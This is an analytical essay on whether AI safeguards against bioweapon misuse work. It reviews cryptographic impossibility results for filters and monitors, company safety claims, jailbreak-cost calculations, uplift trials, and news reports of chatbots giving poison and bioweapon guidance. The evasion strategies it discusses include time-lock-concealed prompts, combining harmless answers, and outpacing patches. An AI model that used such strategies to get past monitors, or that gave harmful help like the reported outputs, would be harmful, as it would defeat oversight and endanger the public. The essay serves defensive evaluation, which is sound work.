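Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, used cryptography to study filters that run outside a model. Their main theorem concerns prompt filters, which read a request before the model does. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many processors work on them. Under these assumptions, for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model has time to solve the puzzle that conceals the harmful request and the filter does not.

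The speed assumption is realistic. Developers want filters that use little computation, and the classifiers Anthropic runs on its products use far less than the model. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the model, the developer could use the filter as the product, but would then need a way to make the filter safe.

Two further theorems cover any filter fast enough to be practical, but only if the model has a back door through which it cooperates with the malicious user by means of a cryptographic key. Nobody has suggested that GPT-5 has such a back door.

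The theorem on output filters is the most relevant to the generation monitor. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, so the theorem would still apply if OpenAI used a more powerful monitor.

In this proof, however, the harm depends on hidden content that no feasible computation can recover, so a novice reading the text could not recover it either. In the pathways OpenAI worries about, a text is dangerous because a person can read and follow it, and a good enough monitor should be able to read it too. The theorem fits better where the harm appears only after someone acts on the output. Ball and colleagues think that in some situations nobody can judge an action without carrying it out. In biology,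 this might apply to a new design whose effects experts could not predict. Such a design would be closer to the novel threats in OpenAI's Critical level than to the known threats in GPT-5's threat model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters that have no access to a model's internals. This goes further than their theorems, which show only that some models defeat all such filters. They admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but note that contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to matter. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical. The theft is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it isn't evidence that the models now on sale have this particular weakness.

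### What the proofs leave open

All these theorems concern whether a check can be perfect, not how often it fails. They are compatible with a monitor that catches 84% of dangerous answers and with one that catches 99.99%. Rice's theorem also applies to antivirus software, which people still find worth running. The proofs are a good reason to distrust any claim that a monitor will always work, but we can't use them to determine whether GPT-5's monitor would have blocked the experts' next useful answer.

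Real monitors also have more information than the theorems assume. OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's exchange classifier both cover the request as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result on outputs doesn't apply to a check that also reads the request, presumably because the request can reveal how the model has re-expressed its answer. Reading the request doesn't solve the problems with programs and combined pieces.

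Some monitors also use the model's reasoning, as in ChatGPT agent, or its internal activity, as in Anthropic's probe and the newer classifiers in GPT-5.6. The 2023 paper explicitly excludes such methods, and Ball and colleagues' results are about filters without this access. The theorems discussed here don't show whether these monitors can work.

Tracking accounts over time is the natural defence against users who combine pieces of information. A company that can see everything an account has asked over several weeks can consider the pieces together. OpenAI has added systems that look for patterns across conversations. But even a complete record of an account's questions would not show what the user had learned from textbooks, colleagues or another company's model.

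A long weapons project helps both the attacker and the company. OpenAI expects weeks or months of use to give it many chances to catch an attacker, but under the leakage theorem, each additional answer raises the limit on what the attacker can learn. Which effect is larger depends on how suspicious the questions look. Repeated blocks build up a record of the attacker, but an attacker who asks only permitted questions leaves no such record unless the company can recognise the pattern across those questions.

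### OpenAI's case that its safeguards are sufficient

OpenAI made three claims about its safeguards when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The first, which it calls robustness, is that users "cannot cause severe harm" along the pathways in its threat model. The second is that if the model helps someone and the system fails to block the text, OpenAI will detect the misuse and respond before it leads to severe harm. The third is that security controls make it less likely that anyone will steal a version of the model that lacks refusals.

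Read literally, the first claim is the kind of guarantee that the theorems make doubtful. But OpenAI also accepts that someone may find a new universal jailbreak after release, so the argument depends on the second claim. OpenAI has to notice and stop an attacker before the attacker can complete the project.

OpenAI lists four remaining risks, including disagreement about where dual-use content becomes dangerous and forbidden text that appears briefly while the agent is working. Another risk comes from the less restricted version of the model for approved customers, which makes overall safety depend partly on those customers' own security. OpenAI relies on vetting to keep this risk small.

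The fourth is incremental leakage, which Glukhov and colleagues studied. A user might ask for slightly more detail each time, or combine harmless answers from several sessions. OpenAI rates this risk as low because novices in one of its experiments did not gain significantly from using ChatGPT agent. The experiment is weak support for that rating because participants took hour-long quizzes, which could not measure what someone might accumulate over weeks. It also tested only novices, and one more answer may be most useful to an expert who already has nearly everything.

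OpenAI's main published evidence for the second claim is the two-day enforcement test, in which staff banned every active red-teamer. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were active. If all 16 experts from the main ChatGPT agent campaign were active, catching all of them would support, with 95% confidence, a detection rate above 83% for people who behave as they did.

This test leaves out the hardest parts of monitoring. The traffic came from red-teamers, so the results don't show how many innocent biologists would also have been flagged for review, or whether reviewers would have picked out an attacker among them. OpenAI also doesn't report how long each ban took, although its argument depends on banning attackers quickly. A more informative test would hide a few patient testers in a month of ordinary traffic and tell them to avoid attention. OpenAI could then record when it banned each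 tester and how much useful material they had obtained by then.

### Anthropic's standard

Anthropic made a similar argument two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires safeguards that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) does not quantify this requirement, because no solid statistics exist on how often AI might help people make bioweapons. The company aims to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way.

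This standard is modest because Anthropic can meet it even if skilled people can still break the system with enough effort. When the company first committed to it, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and it aimed to end that situation. In its public challenge, which used earlier classifiers, the four people who answered all eight questions needed an estimated 50 hours on average and at least 33. Anthropic warns that the released classifiers may be less robust because they are smaller and the company wanted them to block fewer harmless requests.

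Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a three-part plan: make universal jailbreaks hard to find, detect any that people do find, and use what the company learns to improve the classifiers. To detect them, slower and more accurate monitors check conversations afterwards, outside contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and a bounty of up to $26,000 gives people a reason to report what they find.

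The plan also depends on an attacker needing a lot of help. Anthropic expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It admits that a person might instead get a good plan quickly and carry it out without the model, but it provisionally leaves this case out of its main analysis. It says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance. The safeguards also don't aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

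Leaving out short interactions may have been reasonable for the models of May 2025, but it probably becomes less reasonable as models improve. A better model might give in one session what used to take dozens of exchanges and corrections, so the attacker would need a working jailbreak for much less time.

### A safety case with numbers

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer, to show how test results could support a decision about release. Its main claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected harm from an AI assistant stays below a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths per year. To defend this, the developer has to establish that:

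- the assistant can cause this kind of harm only by helping novices along the pathway studied;
- the tests give a cautious estimate of the risk over the coming month, and that estimate is below the threshold;
- the developer can correct the product within a month if the risk starts to rise;
- the safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

The hypothetical developer first asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots each red-teamer's number of successful requests against hours spent. Graders score every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's).

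Bans are awkward to test, because a red-teamer who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues therefore let testers keep their accounts, but add time to their totals whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. AISI also tested OpenAI's safeguards without bans, but OpenAI does not mention correcting for the time testers would have lost to them.

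The developer then estimates whether the extra time would put people off. Suppose a project takes a novice 1,000 hours without the assistant and 600 hours with an unprotected one. If getting past the safeguards adds 500 hours, the protected assistant no longer saves any time. In less clear cases, the developer combines the hours with an estimate of how long such people would keep trying, and calculates how much the assistant raises the risk.

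The 380 hours of work and three useful answers from OpenAI's API campaign for GPT-5 are a small part of what this method needs. A full case would also need each tester's results over time, a representative set of requests, the time lost to bans and an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI doesn't state such a level in its argument for ChatGPT agent.

Anthropic's objection to numbers still has some merit, because the estimate of how long people would keep trying comes partly from expert surveys. A figure calculated from guesses may look more precise than it is. But once the guesses are explicit, a critic can change one and see how much the result changes, which is much harder with a phrase like "significant obstacles". The example also covers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so OpenAI's expert pathway would need a separate case.

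### How patching time changes the cost

The time needed to find a jailbreak means little without knowing how long the jailbreak will keep working. Suppose an attacker needs access to a model throughout a 12-week project, and that each new method of getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours to find. The number of methods needed is the length of the project divided by the working life of a method, rounded up:

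| Time until the developer patches a method | Methods needed | Hours spent finding them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 28 | 2,800 |
| 6 weeks | 2 | 200 |
| Never noticed | 1 | 100 |

Twelve weeks contain 2,016 hours, so one person working around the clock could not find 28 methods in that time, but a team of five working eight hours every day could. With a patch after six weeks, the whole search takes one person about five weeks full-time.

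The published figures span a similar range. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. If each method took 50 hours to find and worked for 10 days, the attacker would need nine methods and 450 hours, or a little over five hours a day. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models every 24 hours. At 100 hours per method, the attacker would then need 8,400 hours. If the developer instead took the full month (30 days) that Clymer and colleagues allow for correcting the product, the attacker would need only 300 hours.

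Fast patching also does little if methods are easy to find. In 2025, an expert working for AISI needed about seven hours to break the stronger of two systems. At that rate, even if the developer patched every method after three days, the attacker would spend only 196 hours finding methods over the whole project.

A method works until the developer notices it and fixes it, and noticing may well take longer than fixing. If a developer needs 30 days to notice a method, the attacker in the table needs three methods whether the fix then takes one day or ten. Bounties and searches of public forums help with methods that people report or publish, but not with those their discoverers keep secret, which the developer has to find in its own traffic.

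The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs continuous access to the model. An attacker who could save up the questions and ask them all in one weekend would need only one method, and even a patch made within three days would come too late. If permitted answers alone could teach the attacker enough, the attacker would need no method, so the developer would have nothing to patch.

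## Experiments on whether the content helps people

A biologist who calls an answer actionable may be imagining a reader who already knows how to work in a laboratory. A novice has to choose the right materials, handle them properly, notice when something has gone wrong and work out why. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Novices are also less likely to spot a model's mistakes. OpenAI judged three of GPT-5's answers practically useful, but that doesn't show that an untrained person could have used them.

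Uplift studies test whether access to an AI model helps people complete a task. Researchers usually give two groups the same task and internet access, give only one group the model, and compare the results. Because both groups can search the web, the comparison doesn't credit the model with information that participants could easily have found themselves. The results depend heavily on whether the model's safeguards are on and whether the task is to write something or make something.

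### OpenAI's quizzes for novices

OpenAI ran an uplift study before it released ChatGPT agent. It piloted the study with experienced red-teamers who had no background in biosafety, then hired contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering subjects other than biology. Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. One quiz was about abrin, a plant toxin, and the other about anthrax. Each had 10 to 15 long-answer questions, with partial credit for how specific and complete the answers were.

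| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points |

The published margins of error imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −3 to +15 points on the abrin quiz and −13 to +11 on the anthrax quiz. The agent could therefore have raised abrin scores by a third or slightly lowered them.

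OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's *d* of 0.6. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Judging by the published margins, 0.6 corresponds to about 14 points on the abrin quiz and 16 on the anthrax quiz. The observed differences correspond to about 0.25 on the abrin quiz and −0.03 on the anthrax quiz.

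OpenAI reports p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a starting assumption is true. OpenAI's starting assumption was that the effect was no larger than 0.6, whereas researchers usually assume that there is no effect. The high p-values mean that the data gave no sign of an effect above 0.6. They don't mean that there is a 95% or 99% chance that the agent is useless to novices.

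The quiz results give some evidence against a large effect. If we test instead whether the effect is smaller than 0.6, the p-value is one minus the published figure, or about 0.05 for abrin and 0.01 for anthrax. The abrin quiz is therefore only borderline evidence against a large benefit, and neither quiz rules out a smaller one.

Averages can also hide a few people who benefited a lot. The best scorers matter more than the average, because an attack needs only one capable person. Judging by the margins of error on the abrin quiz, scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it. Some participants may have gained a great deal while others lost time to refusals. The anthrax scores don't show this pattern, so the difference may be due to chance, but OpenAI could check by publishing the distribution of scores.

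The safeguards were apparently on, which is the main limitation for judging the monitor. OpenAI calls the exercise a safeguard test, and participants used a pre-release version of the ordinary product. They may have gained little because the model refused, because the monitor blocked its answers, or because the answers they received didn't help. The quizzes are therefore evidence about the protected product, but they don't measure how much the blocked text would have helped the same people.

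### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, because the models in their trial ran without safety classifiers. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked.

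For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory in four-hour sessions. The five tasks used a harmless virus to model steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

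The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, because far fewer people succeeded than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. It is most useful as an upper limit, since it suggests that AI access is unlikely to triple success rates.

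The models did seem to help people make progress. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. More people in the AI group might have finished with more time, or the later steps may depend on skills the models couldn't teach.

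Participants' experiences suggest problems both with the models and with using them. On a task that involved joining pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but its requests were correct about as often. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a photograph to the model. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI access came to think it helped them less, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped.

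In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, someone who helped run the trial reports that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had made predictions, and that some of them lowered their estimates of the risk. But the author warns that such trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, where users have longer to learn how to get good help from it. On the other hand, a real project would be harder in that it would require people to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not.

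Four new leading models came out during the trial, including GPT-5, which participants could use only for the last two weeks. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about GPT-5 in particular. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted.

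Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot with eight people that found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so Anthropic suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had thought. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues started from the opposite view in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), that an untrained person mainly lacks skill rather than knowledge. Their pilot used staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology.

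The larger trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task specialists had expected to depend heavily on training from a mentor. But far fewer participants than expected managed the DNA and virus tasks. Tacit knowledge probably protects us more at some steps than at others, so relying on it as a general barrier would be risky.

### Planning trials

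Studies in which people only have to write a plan find larger effects. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had 8 to 10 people each, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

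In 2026, Anthropic ran a similar trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The rubric listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols by the 12 people who used a helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two critical failures.

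A plan can therefore improve a great deal and still be almost certain to fail. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, a protocol with an average of *f* failures would avoid all of them with probability

(1 − *f*/18)¹⁸.

| Average critical failures | Chance of avoiding all 18 |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (with Opus 4.6) | 0.03% |
| 4.3 (with Mythos Preview) | 0.7% |
| 1.8 (the level Anthropic would consider notable) | 15% |

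These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors are not independent. But they show how written plans might improve steadily for years without producing any successes, and then successes might rise rapidly once few errors remain. Even with a flawless protocol, people would still have to do difficult laboratory work.

These trials are small, and their conditions vary. An earlier group with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, but its members could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols on its own with software tools, and these averaged 4.0 failures. The biologists apparently added little to what the model could do alone.

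The newest planning trial, in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), tested whether an unreleased version of the Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The sample was small, one participant's score was an outlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. The developers nevertheless concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. A comparison between two models can't establish this, because both might help equally. Low scores in both groups would be better evidence, but they would still need to be compared with the scores of people using only the internet.

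### Biology questions on a computer

The largest measured gains are in answering difficult questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked on the written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the long problems and coding tasks.

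Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. That is still a large effect, much larger than any in the laboratory trial.

One of the question sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and others developed to measure the practical knowledge virologists use when experiments go wrong. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick out all the true ones, so guessing rarely works. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

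| Who answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
| Experts with only the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% |

The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from colleagues, which makes the comparison with them less impressive. On a separate molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI models scored 25.3%. The best model alone scored 49.2%, so the novices would have done much better by copying its answers. They may not have known how to get the best answer from the model, or when to trust it.

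Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with AI models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. But these participants didn't necessarily defeat a safeguard, since many of their questions may have looked like ordinary science, which the models are allowed to discuss. The finding still shows that novices can get a lot of help with dual-use biology without being skilled at jailbreaking.

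Whether an AI model outperforms experts also depends on the test. When OpenAI asked models to find errors in common laboratory protocols, the helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about tacit knowledge in weapons work, every model scored above 63%, which only the top fifth of experts reached, but none matched the experts' consensus score of 80%. Multiple-choice questions can test whether someone has heard of a practical trick, but not whether they can perform it.

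### Expert ratings of unprotected models

Experts who try a helpful-only model can judge long answers that multiple-choice tests can't capture. Seven specialists rated ChatGPT agent's success at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought its answers were close to an expert's, but found it less reliable when it had to use tools. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because these people already have laboratory experience and judgement. A beginner would still need practical skills, though the specialists worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

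SecureBio's staff found the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that needed little searching and better on tasks that needed a lot. On ten very hard questions that depended mainly on finding the right publications, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent failed all 15 hard virology questions that o3 also usually failed. Two virologists who spent about 10 hours with the agent noted that it could handle background, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, which earlier models did less well.

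Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to rate Mythos Preview from 0 (no useful information beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The median was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts felt that the model helped most where the user knew least. One pointed out that this might partly be an illusion, since people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

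By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR warned that the company's human evaluations of the next version might involve fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. A couple of unusually strict or generous experts could change the result.

Experts are well placed to judge whether an answer is correct, but they find it much harder to predict what a novice will do with it. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They were too optimistic about both groups and expected a benefit that the trial didn't find. This is a reason to be cautious about ratings of how much a model would help someone else.

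Experts' predictions about people like themselves may be more reliable, and they suggest that the trials have mostly studied the wrong group. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers carry out gene-editing experiments successfully. Someone with laboratory skills who lacks knowledge of one specialised area may gain much more from a good answer than a novice would. In its post, METR recommends starting now to design trials with expert participants, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the task is new research.

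### How much publicly available information matters

A common objection to this research is that AI models learned their biology from published sources, so an attacker could find the same material without them and blocking an answer would protect very little. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made a broader case for scepticism in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, published in December 2024. They found that studies of the danger were at an early stage, often speculative, and weak in their methods and transparency. In their view, the evidence did not suggest that the language models of the time posed an immediate risk.

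Anthropic responds to the first point that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website can't help when an experiment goes wrong. The results on the Virology Capabilities Test support this. The novices in the control group could search the whole web but got only about one question in 20 right.

Another test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the benefit may come from help with finding papers. In a long virology problem, participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Those with AI models scored 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% of those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models lost their advantage because nobody had to search for the paper. This is only weak evidence, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help, but it fits SecureBio's finding that ChatGPT agent improved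 on o3 mainly by searching.

An answer could therefore be dangerous even if every fact in it is public. It saves time for someone who would have needed months to find, select and combine those facts, and it helps even more if that person would otherwise have given up. The objection that the facts are public is much stronger when the person is an expert who already knows the literature, or when the answer is a single fact that appears in any textbook. To judge how much a leaked answer matters, a reviewer should ask how long the person would have needed to get as far without it.

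The size of the benefit also depends on the resources we compare the model with. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for High capability and Anthropic's 2023 baseline for Mythos Preview both mostly leave out the rival AI models that people can use today. Such baselines are suitable for measuring how much AI has changed the overall risk, but to measure how much its own release adds, a company needs to compare it with current alternatives, as in the Beam trial.

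The usual reply to Peppin and colleagues is that models have become much stronger since 2024. This seems right for written work. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the experts' level on virology troubleshooting to comfortably above it within a year, and its scores kept rising in 2026. Researchers have also improved their methods. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

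But the best laboratory evidence still fits the sceptics' view fairly well, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. The September review relies on the same trial for its account of laboratory work by novices. Current models score better on tests, so a repeat of the trial with them would probably find a larger benefit. We can't infer how much larger from the scores, because the mid-2025 models already outperformed experts on virology questions when novices struggled to use them.

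### Measuring uplift with the safeguards on

Most of these trials test a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, while OpenAI's quizzes apparently tested one with its safeguards on. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) proposes a way to measure how safeguards change what a biology assistant provides. It uses pairs of similar questions, one harmless and one dual-use, and defines selectivity as the difference in how often the system intervenes on each type.

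A system may contain both the original company's refusals and a filter that somebody else added. Let *P* be 1 if the company's model refuses and 0 otherwise, and let *D* be 1 if the added filter then intervenes. The final result is

*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*)*D*,

so the filter gets credit only for requests that the model didn't already refuse. Suppose the model refuses 60% of dual-use questions and 10% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 50 points. If the filter blocks half of everything that remains, the system intervenes on 80% and 55%. It now blocks more dangerous requests, but its selectivity has fallen to 25 points.

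In Mahato's tests, two of six combinations of model and filter met the study's standard, but both used Claude Opus. Opus's own refusals provided 55.3 points of selectivity, while adding the filter lowered selectivity by 4.3 points in one combination and didn't change it in the other. On 104 new pairs of questions, both combinations still intervened more often on the riskier questions. But the upper bounds on how often they interfered with harmless ones were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the study's limit of 20%.

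Mahato also used other AI models as judges to try to measure what information remained in the answers that users received. None of the judges passed the study's reliability checks, so Mahato doesn't claim that the safeguards removed dangerous content. The study didn't measure human performance. "Uplift" in its title means a change in the system's benchmark results.

A trial could directly measure how much the withheld text helps people by comparing three groups: one using only the internet, one using the protected product, and one using a helpful-only version of the same model. If the groups scored 40%, 45% and 60% respectively on a suitable task, the helpful-only model would add 20 points over the internet alone, and the safeguards would remove 15 of them. None of the trials described here had all three groups.

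For a conventional two-sided test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on OpenAI's abrin quiz, such a trial would need about 250 people in each group. Researchers would also have to give some of those people a model without safeguards, which is a good reason to use harmless substitute tasks like those in the laboratory trial.

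## What has been seen in real use

Trials use volunteers and harmless tasks, so they can't show what people ask for outside an experiment, or what they receive. Three disclosures in 2026 provide partial evidence. In April the New York Times described conversations scientists had shared with it. In July the Wall Street Journal reported on requests from ChatGPT users, and in September Anthropic published five cases from its own records.

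### The Wall Street Journal investigation

The Journal's investigation appeared on 25 July, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). It found that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that such requests had surged after OpenAI upgraded the chatbot in summer 2025. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not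 tell the police.

The figure of "hundreds" counts the people who asked. Reports of the investigation don't give the number who got a dangerous answer, or the share of answers the experts considered accurate. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests were about poisons. This affects what we can learn about the generation monitor from the episode, because OpenAI's high-risk dual-use category covers self-replicating agents, and poisons don't replicate. The weaponization category may cover some toxins, but a monitor could apply OpenAI's classification correctly and still pass some answers about poisons.

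It is also unclear which model wrote the answers. GPT-5 is the most likely candidate. According to The Decoder, the Journal reported that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk in summer 2025, that employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, and that the company lowered its risk rating that autumn. But accounts of the investigation disagree about when the conversations took place. Newsit's Greek report *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων* places them in summer 2025, while the Romanian report *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* places them in early 2026, when users may have had a later model. Even in summer 2025, the answers could have come from a version of GPT-5 other than the reasoning version, the one OpenAI treated as High.

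Reports of the investigation do not say whether the generation monitor was running. OpenAI described it as part of the released product, so it probably was, at least for the reasoning version. If it was running, one of the filters missed the answers or the monitor cut them off too late. The experts may also have reviewed text that the monitor had withheld, since a company's records can include answers that the user never saw. The statement that users received guides is evidence against that. OpenAI could settle this by publishing, for each answer the experts thought dangerous, whether the monitor flagged it and whether the user saw it.

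OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could harm people, and that it tests them before release. It also said it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. A spokesperson described the safeguards as "significantly stronger" than before, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. The bans support the claim that OpenAI can identify users who make such attempts. But if the guides did reach users, OpenAI acted only afterwards.

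Banning a user doesn't stop them from using instructions they already have. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* reports that one user asked how to make ricin, a deadly toxin, received a detailed explanation and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, OpenAI says it alerts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk. The published accounts don't explain why this conversation didn't meet that standard. US law generally lets the company decide whether to alert the police, though Newsit notes that members of both parties in Congress have proposed making such reports compulsory.

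Two murders would be far below the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm, so the company could meet its own standard for biological risk even if its product helped someone commit murder.

People sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok. It isn't clear whether they wanted weapons, and the same is true of at least some of the ChatGPT users. People might ask the same questions out of curiosity, for fiction, or as amateur tests of a chatbot's limits and safety.

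### The scientists' transcripts

Scientists gave the New York Times transcripts of more than a dozen chatbot conversations, so we know who was asking and why. Some of these scientists test models for AI companies. According to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, one of them was David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University who has advised the US government on biological threats. An AI company had hired him to test a chatbot before its release.

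In summer 2025, a chatbot Relman was testing explained how to make a notorious pathogen resistant to treatment. It then planned an attack on a public transport system, including how to cause more deaths and avoid capture. Relman said it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, so outsiders can't find out whether a monitor was running or whether the released product would have withheld the plan.

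His account points to a weakness in scoring answers against a rubric. A rubric's writers decide beforehand which points matter, so the rubric may give no weight to a dangerous idea that the model adds unprompted.

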